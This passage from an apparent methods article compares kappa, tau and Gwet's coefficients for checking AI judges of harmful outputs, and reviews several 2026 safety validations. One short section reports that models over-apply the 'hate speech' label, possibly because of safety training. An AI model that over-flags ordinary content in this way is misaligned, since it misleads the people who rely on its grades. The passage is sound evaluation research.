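The 0.10 rule can also count two scores as the same conclusion when they would lead to different decisions. Pathologist 5's two scores are only 0.07 apart, but if a candidate needed 0.70 to qualify, pathologist 5 would pass on quadratic kappa and fail on tau-b. De Raadt and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions could differ substantially for researchers who apply fixed guidelines, and they leave the question to later work.

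The second dataset has 31 teachers, each rated by two observers on 35 four-level items. Tau-b and quadratic kappa were within 0.10 of each other for 30 of the teachers. The observers' means never differed by much more than half a level, so the offset was unlikely to make the two statistics differ much. Linear kappa was within 0.10 of tau-b for only 8 of the 31 teachers and 5 of the 21 pairs of pathologists.

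### What the simulations leave out

Harm grading differs from these simulations in ways that make a large disagreement more likely. The simulated ratings were symmetrical, with about a third of the items at the middle level and roughly a sixth at each of the others. Severity samples usually have most of their outputs at the bottom. (The same three judges score differently on a balanced sample.)

The simulated offset was also modest, at half a standard deviation, or about 0.6 of a level on the five-level scale. It lowers quadratic kappa by about 10%. Judge A's offset is 0.92 of a level, which is about a full standard deviation because its grades and the humans' are less spread out than the simulated grades. The formula for quadratic kappa squares the difference in means, so this larger offset lowers kappa by 35%.

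The simulations also could not produce a judge like B or C, because they generated errors by adding ordinary scatter, which makes small errors common and very large ones extremely rare. Judge B makes no small errors and four very large ones, and Judge C merges levels. Under the 0.10 rule, tau-b and quadratic kappa lead to the same conclusion for Judge B (0.86 and 0.79). They lead to different conclusions for the other two, narrowly for Judge C (0.74 and 0.87) and by a wide margin for Judge A (0.98 and 0.62).

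The choice between tau and kappa seldom seems to matter when kappa has quadratic weights and the two raters have similar means and mostly small errors. Researchers can't know in advance whether an AI judge's ratings fit that description, and one purpose of a validation study is to find out.

De Raadt and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation to researchers who want large disagreements to count for more than small ones, because they say few people object to it and all statistical software includes it. This seems poor advice for checking an AI judge, since Pearson's correlation ignores offsets and therefore ranks Judge A first, at 0.97.

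### Scales with two levels

The disagreement almost disappears if the scale has only two levels, such as "safe" and "harmful". *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that tau-b is then identical to Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and the Matthews correlation coefficient, also called the phi coefficient.

The proof for tau-b takes only a few steps. Let a be the number of outputs that both the judge and the humans flag as harmful, b the number that only the humans flag, c the number that only the judge flags, and d the number that neither flags. A concordant pair combines an output that both flag with one that neither flags, so there are a × d of them. A discordant pair combines an output that only the humans flag with one that only the judge flags, which gives b × c. The humans order every pair made up of one output they flag and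 one they don't, or (a + b) × (c + d) pairs. The judge orders (a + c) × (b + d). Putting these into the formula for tau-b gives the phi coefficient:

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Kappa on two levels has the same numerator, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

Kappa divides by the ordinary average of the two products in its denominator, while phi divides by their geometric mean. An average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. For a judge that does better than chance, kappa is lower than phi unless the judge and the humans flag the same number of outputs.

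The gap between kappa and phi is usually small. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, the humans flag 50 of 100 outputs and the judge flags 60, including 40 of those 50. Kappa is 0.400 and phi is 0.408. In another, the humans flag 10 outputs and the judge flags 5 of those and no others. Kappa is 0.643 and phi is 0.688. Kappa falls to 80% of phi only when the odds that the judge flags an output are four times the humans' odds or a quarter of them, as when the judge flags half of all outputs and the humans flag a fifth.

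The three invented judges produce two-level data if a team asks only whether each output is at level 2 or above.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged (humans flag 20) | 40 | 16 | 20 |
| Tau-b | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Kappa | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1 |

Both statistics now put Judge C first and Judge A last, the reverse of their order on tau-b with four levels. Judge A's offset pushes 20 outputs from level 1 over the cut, which now lowers tau-b because those outputs are tied with the worse ones. Judge C's merged levels don't lower its scores, because it never confuses outputs on opposite sides of the cut.

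The choice of cutoff now matters more than the choice of statistic. If the team sets the cutoff at level 1 instead, Judge C misses half of the 40 qualifying outputs, and its tau-b falls to 0.61 and its kappa to 0.55. Judge B scores 0.92 on both. Judge A flags everything, so its kappa is 0 and its tau-b is undefined.

Rao and Callison-Burch advise researchers with two-level data to report only one of the identical coefficients, because several matching numbers look like independent evidence. They recommend reporting kappa as well, because the gap between kappa and phi reflects how differently the judge and the humans use the "harmful" label. For ordinal scores such as 1-to-5 ratings, they prefer weighted kappa or another agreement coefficient for ordered levels. They don't argue for this preference in detail, as their proofs cover only two-level data.

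Neither phi nor kappa shows which kind of error a judge makes more often. In the example with a kappa of 0.400, the judge misses 10 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones. A judge that missed 20 and wrongly flagged 10 would get the same kappa and phi, although it would let twice as many harmful outputs through.

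## Rater leniency and the mix of cases

Prevalence and the judge's offset from the human raters separately affect the marginals of an agreement table. Prevalence sets the row totals, which are the numbers of outputs at each human level. The judge's ratings distribute each row's outputs across the columns, and an offset shifts them toward higher or lower judge levels within the row.

A developer can try to correct a judge's offset, but prevalence depends on the sample and can change even when the judge stays the same. An offset mainly lowers kappa, as it did for Judge A, while a new mix of cases can change both kappa and tau.

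### Nine models rate hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gives the most detailed measurement of such offsets. It uses the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. The comments are by people, so this is not quite a test of AI judges, but the task of grading harmful text on ordered scales is similar.

Raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment and respectfulness, through insult and dehumanization, to calls for violence and genocide. The final question, whether the comment is hate speech, has three possible answers, and the others have five.

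Nine language models answered the same questions about 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, and about a larger set of 5,990. Sachdeva and Boudol then fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing for separating the difficulty of an exam from the strictness of its markers. It describes how a rater chooses between one response and the response just below it:

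log(probability of the higher response / probability of the lower one) = θ − δ − α − τ

| Term | What it measures | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How hateful the comment is | Higher ratings |
| δ (delta) | How much it takes to endorse the question; more for genocide than for insult | Lower ratings |
| α (alpha) | How reluctant the rater is to flag | Lower ratings |
| τ (tau) | How hard the step between these two responses is | Lower ratings |

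The symbols are unrelated to Kendall's tau and Krippendorff's alpha. Sachdeva and Boudol call α the rater's "severity", which is also easy to misread because a rater with high severity gives lower hate ratings.

Because the terms are added together, α measures a rater's offset after adjusting for the comments and questions the rater got, whereas a difference between mean grades makes no such adjustment. To compare the models with people, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed θ and δ at the values estimated from the human ratings, and estimated α and τ from the models' answers on the reference comments.

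| Model | α | Odds of the higher response, compared with a rater at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 times |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 times |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 times |

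All nine models flag more readily than the median human rater. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (the correlation between α and a general capability index was 0.52).

The offset also depends on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most models became more reluctant to choose the higher response, and for GPT-OSS 120B the odds of choosing it fell by a factor of 1.84. Asking the questions one at a time changed MiniMax M2.5's offset from −0.40 to −1.03 but did not change Claude Opus 4.6's. So a developer's correction for one prompt may be wrong for another.

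### What tau and kappa would have shown

A rank correlation would have shown little sign of these offsets. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, and its scores for the 5,990 comments had a Spearman correlation of 0.916 with the human scores. If the scores were normally distributed, Kendall's tau would be about 0.75, which is lower only because tau measures the same agreement on a different scale. Both figures are for the nine models combined, after the Rasch model has removed each one's α. A single model's raw grades would probably follow the human order less closely.

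Kappa responds to an offset between the judge's ratings and the humans', but a small offset has little effect on quadratic kappa because the formula squares the difference in means. If the judge's mean is a quarter of a level above the humans' and both sets of ratings have a variance of 1.5, the offset lowers quadratic kappa by only 2%.

The models agreed closely with the median human answer on most questions. The next table gives the average quadratic kappa for six of the ten and the direction in which the models generally departed from their own overall tendency.

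| Question | Mean quadratic kappa | Models' departure |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.92 | No general pattern reported |
| Sentiment | 0.90 | No general pattern reported |
| Violence | 0.87 | More reluctant |
| Genocide | 0.79 | More reluctant |
| Dehumanization | 0.73 | More reluctant |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | More ready to flag |

The two lowest kappas are almost equal, although the models erred in opposite directions. 65% of people rated a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanizing, but only two of the nine models did. 75% of people rated a comment about violence against disabled people as a call for genocide, but only one model did. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the extreme questions more literally than people do, but apply the general label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a targeted group. They suspect that safety training causes the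 models to apply that label so broadly.

Subtracting the same constant from all of a judge's ratings would not correct this, because an adjustment that fixed the hate speech question would make the models even less likely to recognize genocide. Tau calculated on one question at a time would not show the problem, except through its effect on ties.

An offset that differs between groups of comments does lower tau, because it changes how comments in one group rank against those in another. Such differences were common here too, with 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group departing significantly from the model's usual behavior. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A pooled tau would fall a little, but it would not show which group was responsible.

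Neither Kendall's tau nor weighted kappa would have shown how the models used the response options. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, the estimated steps between options (τ, not Kendall's tau) were out of order, so some options were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with one another on violence (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.76).

### The same judges on a balanced sample

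To see the effect of prevalence alone, suppose the three invented judges behave as before but grade 200 new outputs, 50 at each human level. Judge A still grades one level too high (up to the cap), Judge B still calls half of the worst outputs harmless (now 25 of 50), and Judge C still uses only the two ends of the scale.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b, original sample | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
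| Tau-b, balanced sample | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Quadratic kappa, original sample | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Quadratic kappa, balanced sample | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Linear kappa, original sample | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Linear kappa, balanced sample | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Judge B drops from second place to last on both tau-b and quadratic kappa. A team using quadratic kappa to choose between Judges A and B would pick B on the original sample and A on the balanced one.

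Judge B scores worse because its only fault is at level 3, which has grown from 8% of the sample to 25%. It now gets 12.5% of outputs wrong, up from 4%. Its observed quadratic penalty per 100 outputs triples, from 36 to 112.5, while the penalty expected by chance rises by only about half, from 168 to 250. It also reverses 17% of the pairs that the human raters ordered, up from 4%.

Judge C's tau-b rises for the opposite reason. Most of the pairs it wrongly tied in the original sample consisted of a harmless output and a level 1 output, and such pairs are now much less common. The judge now makes 50 errors per 100 outputs instead of 32, but the chance penalty rises by almost the same proportion, so its quadratic kappa barely changes.

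Judge A's kappa rises partly because the scale stops at 3. The judge can't grade a level-3 output too high, so its average offset is smaller in the sample with more level-3 outputs, at 0.75 of a level instead of 0.92. The measured size of an offset can therefore depend on the mix of cases.

The right sample depends on what the team wants to know. Testing on the original mix measures how the judge performs on a typical batch, if typical batches have the same mix. Balancing the sample gives the worst outputs as much weight as the harmless ones. This is a choice about how much each matters, even if the researchers balanced the sample only to get enough severe cases.

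### The kappa paradox

When most outputs in a sample are harmless, kappa can be very low even though the judge and the humans agree almost all the time. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study that uses several AI judges to confirm failures in adversarial tests, notes that Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as the paradox of high agreement and low kappa.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of the outputs that human raters consider harmful and 10% of those they consider harmless. Its exact agreement with the humans is 90% whatever the mix of harmful and harmless outputs.

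| Share of outputs that are harmful | Exact agreement | Kappa | Tau-b | Flagged outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 8% |

When harm is rare, randomly shuffling the judge's verdicts would still match the humans most of the time, so 90% agreement is less impressive. The last column suggests that the fall in kappa reflects a real problem. At 1% prevalence, eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms, which a reviewer working through them would notice. Tau-b also falls, although people usually discuss the paradox as a problem with kappa.

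Skew makes each error lower kappa more, but it doesn't produce a low kappa unless the errors are numerous compared with the rare cases. If the humans flag 5 of 100 outputs, and the judge flags four of those and one other, kappa is still 0.79. *AdversaBench* says that kappa can collapse under skew even if judges agree on the hard cases, which therefore needs some qualification.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example that looks more troubling, in which two raters sort 125 cases into "+" and "−".

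| | Rater B: + | Rater B: − | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: + | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| Rater A: − | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 5 | 125 |

Raters A and B agree on 94% of cases, yet kappa is −0.02. (Gwet gives −0.03 for a close relative of kappa.) If "−" means harmful, Rater A is the human and Rater B is the judge, then the judge has missed both harmful outputs and flagged five harmless ones, so a score near zero fairly describes its ability to find harm. Gwet regards the low score as contrary to intuition, since raters who agree so often should count as reliable.

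The same pattern appears on ordinal scales. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which checks summaries of legal reasoning, reports that two annotators gave the same mark for a summary's form in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Linear and quadratic kappa were both −0.11. Those figures would fit a sample of 14 summaries in which the annotators agreed on eleven, and one annotator marked a point lower on two of the others and the second annotator on one. The marks in such a sample would barely vary. The low kappa is a reason to collect more varied cases, but it is weak evidence of how careful the annotators were.

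In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was exactly zero on some subsets because one annotator had given every item the same label. We can't tell from the ratings whether that annotator would have recognized an item that deserved a different label.

Feinstein and Cicchetti's second paradox is that unweighted kappa can be slightly higher for a judge with an offset than for one whose errors balance out, even when both agree exactly with the humans equally often. Suppose that, of 100 outputs, the judge and the humans both flag 5, both pass 85, and disagree on 10. Kappa is 0.44 if the disagreements split evenly and 0.46 if they all run in one direction. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the general result that, for a fixed rate of exact agreement, kappa is lower when the raters' marginals are similar.

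### Do balanced labels raise chance agreement?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*, a large study that tested 21 AI judges on three sets of paired responses. Each judge chose the better response in a pair, and on one set, MT-Bench, it could also call a tie. They subtract kappa from exact agreement and call the difference "kappa deflation". It averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, and they explain that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance.

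If two raters use each label as often as each other, the chance agreement in kappa is lowest when the labels are balanced. With three labels used equally often, it is 1/3. If both raters use one label 90% of the time and the others 5% each, it is 0.815.

The gap itself follows from the definition of kappa:

exact agreement − kappa = (1 − exact agreement) × chance / (1 − chance)

If chance agreement is 1/3, 85% exact agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, whereas Norman and colleagues say that 85% corresponds to about 0.48. The next table shows the kappa the formula gives for the average exact agreement of their 21 judges, assuming balanced labels.

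| Set | Mean exact agreement | Gap predicted by the formula | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, three labels | 83% | 8.5 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench, two labels | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| RewardBench, two labels | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |

The formula works for the two sets with two labels. RewardBench has the smallest gap because the judges make the fewest errors there. Norman and colleagues attribute the small gap to imbalanced labels, but the labels were close to balanced because they had randomized which response came first. They also note that without this randomization, every correct answer would be in first position and kappa would be zero for every judge, which is the effect of extreme skew.

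The MT-Bench gap is much too large for chance correction to explain, and probably arises because the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that the humans tied from exact agreement, but seem to include them in kappa. Suppose the humans tied a fifth of comparisons and split the rest evenly, and the judge never called a tie. Exact agreement of 85% on the untied comparisons would then be 68% on all comparisons. Chance agreement would be 40%, and kappa would be 0.47, close to the reported value.

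The paper's main advice, to report kappa beside exact agreement, still holds despite the mistake. It applies more strongly to harm ratings, where the labels really are skewed.

### Gwet's alternative and the case against it

Gwet responds to the paradox by changing the chance term. Under kappa, agreement on any case could be due to chance. Gwet instead assumes that raters judge most cases with certainty and correctly, and toss a coin on the rest. Agreement is then due to chance only where at least one rater tossed a coin, and the raters will agree on half of those cases.

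Nobody can observe how often raters guess at random, so Gwet estimates it from the marginals. The estimate is high when raters split their labels evenly and very low when nearly all labels are the same. If p is the average share of "+" labels, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p). The resulting coefficient, AC1, is 0.94 for the table of 125 cases.

For more than two labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance term as the sum of p(1 − p) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. AC2 extends this to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses, much as weighted kappa does. For a scale with K levels, its chance term is the same sum multiplied by the total credit over all cells of the agreement table, then divided by K(K − 1).

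Researchers increasingly report these coefficients when ratings are skewed. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, describes them as more stable than kappa for such ratings. *From Judgments to Issues* says AC2 gives a more faithful picture of its annotators. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which, with several raters and two labels, AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa.

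Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same marginals would disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a result, for a fixed rate of agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become more skewed, whereas kappa falls. For the judge with 90% agreement in the earlier table, AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and then 0.89 as harm becomes rarer, while the share of the judge's flags that are correct drops from 90% to 8%.

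AC1 can also be high when two raters' labels have no positive association. In Vach and Gerke's example, each rater labels 90% of cases positive, and they never label the same case negative. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest rate possible when each labels 90% positive. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

Vach and Gerke mention that AC2 has a similar weakness. The next table shows how serious it can be, using the invented judges and one more that answers 0 every time. Both statistics use quadratic weights.

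| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, original sample | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0 |
| AC2, original sample | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Kappa, balanced sample | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0 |
| AC2, balanced sample | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

On the original sample, the judge that never finds any harm has a higher AC2 than Judge A, even though Judge A ranks nearly everything correctly. AC2 is also unstable when prevalence changes. Judge B's AC2 falls from 0.91 to 0.56, a larger drop than in its kappa.

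Gwet's AC1 assumes that an unsure rater guesses at random. A model that defaults to "harmless" whenever it is unsure breaks this assumption, and because its grades are lopsided, the formula treats its guesses as certainties. The assumption is more believable for two careful people grading obvious refusals, who agree on the easy cases because they know the answer. It seems a poor one for testing whether a judge can find rare harm. *Multi-Label Agreement*, following Vach and Gerke, says that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the model of chance and doesn't repair the old estimate.

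Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measures bias against a "true" value defined within his own model, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it. They leave open whether AC1 might have a use of its own.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) recommend using AC2 together with rank correlations to choose judges of legal search results. They compared six judges with human relevance ratings on a scale from 1 to 4. These are four of the judges.

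| Judge | Exact agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AC2, quadratic | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

AC2 is higher than alpha for every judge but ranks these four in the same order, so it would not have changed the choice. Tau is more informative. Llama 2 has the second-highest tau of the six judges but the lowest exact agreement, which suggests that its ratings are offset from the human ones. The paper also wrongly describes AC2 as dividing by a quantity proportional to one minus the sum of the squared label shares. In Gwet's formula, that quantity determines the chance term, and the denominator is one minus the chance term.

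AC2 values should be interpreted by their own standards. Vach and Gerke reject describing AC1 with the verbal labels that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, from "slight" to "almost perfect", because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. The labels are risky with other coefficients too. In *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) applied a range of coefficients to an artificial set of 20 testimonies scored by four raters and got results from 0.04 to 0.92, so the same ratings could count as anything from slight to almost perfect agreement.

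### Reweighting to the mix in deployment

A team can use a sample rich in severe cases and still estimate how well the judge would agree with human raters in normal use. The team weights each output by its severity level's share in deployment divided by that level's share in the sample, then calculates kappa from the weighted counts. For tau, the team weights each pair of outputs by the product of their individual weights.

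Suppose the cases in deployment will follow the original mix of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8%, and the team has the balanced sample of 200.

| Human level | Share in sample | Share in deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 25% | 8% | 0.32 |

Weighting reproduces the proportions of the original tables exactly, so Judge B's quadratic kappa rises back from 0.55 to 0.79 and its tau-b from 0.60 to 0.86. The larger number of severe cases still makes the estimate of Judge B's miss rate more precise. If it misses 4 of 8 severe outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 16% to 84%, but if it misses 25 of 50, the interval runs from about 36% to 64%. However, harmless outputs now carry large weights, so a few chance errors among them can change the result.

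The weights have to match how the team chose the outputs. Many teams have no human ratings yet, so they select outputs by the judge's grades. Suppose a team takes 64 outputs from each of Judge B's four grades. Of the 64 that Judge B graded 0, about 4 are really at level 3. The 192 outputs from the other three grades are all graded correctly.

In this sample Judge B appears to catch 64 of the 68 worst outputs, or 94%, when its true rate is 50%. Its unweighted quadratic kappa is 0.94, compared with 0.55 in the sample balanced by human level. Most of its misses are among the many outputs it graded harmless, and the team has checked only a small share of those. Weighting the sample by how often Judge B gives each grade in deployment, where 64% of its grades are 0 and only 4% are 3, corrects this, while weighting by the human levels does not. But the estimate then depends heavily on the four misses,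 and a sample that happened to contain one or none would make the judge look excellent.

Reweighting by human level also assumes that the judge rates outputs at a given level the same way in the sample and in deployment. This may not hold if the sample's severe cases come from deliberate attacks or were written for the test, because they could be more blatant than severe harm in ordinary use. A judge that catches nine in ten severe cases in the sample may catch far fewer in deployment, and reweighting will not reveal the difference.

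## What published safety studies report, and how far humans agree

Readers can check for an offset or an unusual mix of cases only if a study publishes enough detail. Rao and Callison-Burch audited 24 papers on AI judges and similar evaluators and found that the statistic reported usually depends on the type of verdict. Eleven papers mainly use graded scores, such as 1-to-5 ratings, and most of these report Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's correlation. Seven mainly compare pairs of responses and tend to report accuracy, agreement or win rates.

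None of the audit's 24 entries uses weighted kappa, although Rao and Callison-Burch recommend it for ordinal scores. Even JUDGE-BENCH, which they cite as an example of matching the statistic to the scale, uses kappa for categories and Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. If a study reports only Spearman's correlation for graded ratings, readers can't tell whether the judge grades a level too high.

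The papers also differ in how they treat ties, refusals and invalid outputs. Some exclude them and others count them as valid answers, but the researchers almost never present this as a deliberate choice. The paper that introduced MT-Bench is an exception, and reports agreement both with and without ties.

### Four safety validations from 2026

Four recent safety studies use kappa to check their judges. *MHSafeEval* searches for counseling dialogues in which a chatbot harms a client. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tests ten models on culturally sensitive prompts in 12 South Asian languages. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots answer users with symptoms of psychosis. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) grades how far AI agents comply with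 harmful requests after reading a web page.

| Study | Judge's scale | Sample | Human raters | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MHSafeEval* | 1 to 5, checked only as harmful or not | 100 dialogues | Two counseling experts | 0.33 to 0.39 | Not reported |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Safe, refusal, ambiguous or unsafe | 3,000 responses | 18 bilingual annotators | 0.64, or 0.67 with weights | 0.67 |
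| Reese and colleagues | Seven yes/no questions | 64 responses, 448 answers | Two, without clinical training | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Nawal and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 400 responses | Two graduate students | 0.74 | 0.79 |

None of the four studies reports Kendall's tau alongside kappa. This matters little for the two with yes/no data, because tau-b is usually close to kappa when there are only two levels. For the other two, readers don't know how well the judge orders the responses.

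### Severity grades checked as yes or no

*MHSafeEval* uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge and counts a grade of 2 or more as harmful. The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how often these verdicts matched the experts' yes/no answers.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: harmful | 75 | 7 |
| Expert A: harmless | 5 | 4 |
| Expert B: harmful | 63 | 4 |
| Expert B: harmless | 14 | 9 |

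The judge agrees with expert A on 86.8% of dialogues and with expert B on 80.0%. A judge that labeled every dialogue harmful would agree with A on 90.1% and with B on 74.4%. The kappas of 0.33 and 0.39 are low partly because so few dialogues are harmless (the kappa paradox again, with harm as the common label). But the judge also labels many of those few incorrectly, marking 5 of A's 9 harmless dialogues and 14 of B's 23 as harmful.

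The judge rates dialogues as harmful about as often as A does (80 against 82), but more often than B does (77 against 67). The researchers describe the judge as strongly aligned with the experts. The counts support that description for harmful dialogues, but not for harmless ones.

Yes/no answers can't test how the judge uses levels 2 to 5, but the search procedure relies on those levels because it keeps the most severe dialogue it finds for each type of harm. This works only if the judge orders harmful dialogues correctly, which tau would test. The procedure also stops refining an attack once the grade reaches 2, so the judge must place that boundary where the experts would.

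A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, regraded the chatbots' individual replies. It agreed with GPT-4o-mini on whether a reply was harmful in 53% of cases overall, and in 41% to 62% of cases depending on the chatbot. The researchers compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is correct only if at least one judge rates exactly half the replies as harmful. Kappa would have avoided that assumption. The measured rate of harmful replies seems to depend heavily on which model grades them.

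The experts could also answer "neutral". The study excluded those dialogues, nine for expert A and ten for expert B, which were probably the hardest cases. Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the effect such a decision can have with an invented set of 100 items, where both the judge and the human may say that they cannot assess an item.

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Exact agreement | Kappa |
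|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count as "no" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep as a third answer | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

They recommend reporting how many items remain, since a kappa of 0.7 means less if 40% of the sample has dropped out than if 5% has.

Reese and colleagues deliberately chose yes/no questions. An earlier study of chatbots and mental health had used a 10-point scale and found very little agreement between AI judges and people, perhaps because of the scale and its broad criteria. Narrower questions are easier to agree on, but they discard severity. In their study, when a user described being hunted by green shadows, Llama suggested building a protective barrier. A passing remark that embellished the delusion would get the same "yes" to the question "Does the response embellish the delusion?"

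### One kappa for many questions or languages

The overall kappas in the psychosis study combine answers to seven questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74. The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. The overall 0.74 would mislead a developer who cares mainly about whether responses embellish delusions.

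Pooling can also raise kappa above what the judge achieves on a typical question. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine two questions. The answer to the first is "yes" for 80% of items, and the judge has a kappa of 0.9. The answer to the second is "yes" for 5%, and the judge has a kappa of 0.2. The average of the two kappas is 0.55, but pooling all the answers gives about 0.89 if the judge and the humans say "yes" equally often. (Rao and Callison-Burch put it near 0.85.)

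A judge that answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second every time, without reading the items, would have a kappa of 0 on each question but a pooled kappa of 0.75. Pooled tau has the same weakness, since a judge can raise it by recognizing a prompt's topic. The real judges were clearly doing more, since none had a kappa below 0.34 on any question, but readers know this only because Reese and colleagues published the results for each question separately.

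Those results are imprecise because each is based on 64 responses to 16 prompts, and answers about the same response are not independent. Rao and Callison-Burch advise estimating uncertainty by resampling whole responses, because resampling single answers makes the estimate look too precise. Reese and colleagues ran each judge 25 times, which measures how much the judge varies but not how much the result would change with different prompts.

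Agreement also varies by language in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, from 0.57 for Nepali to 0.69 for Hindi, which complicates the study's comparison of languages. Its main result is that a model's answers to the same prompt got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, would lower that figure even if the models were consistent. A judge that mislabelled 15% of responses at random would give 12 equivalent answers the same label about 14% of the time.

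GPT-4o's errors are probably not independent across translations, so the real effect may be smaller. But we can't tell from a kappa of 0.64 how much of the inconsistency comes from the judge and how much from the models. Having GPT-4o label translations of a single response would test this more directly.

### Which kappa, and which kind of error

Weighted kappa requires ordered categories, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's four labels have no obvious order. They acknowledge this and impose the order unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe. Weighting raises kappa for some prompt types and lowers it for others.

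| Type of prompt | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or conspiracy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gender and caste discrimination | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Harmless control prompts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Offensive or hate speech | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri interpret the overall rise from 0.64 to 0.67 as a sign that many disagreements are near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe". The weights give the same credit to a confusion between "refusal" and "safe", which may not be a disagreement about safety because the guidelines count an appropriate refusal as "safe". The drop in the last two rows suggests that the labels in those disagreements were often far apart in the chosen order. Only the agreement tables could show which labels were involved. Tau would not solve the problem because it also needs an order.

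None of these kappas shows whether the judge is too lenient. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also reviewed 400 responses by hand and found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labeled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labeled unsafe. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because human raters had to choose "unsafe" if a response felt 60/40 unsafe, but GPT-4o's prompt had no such rule.

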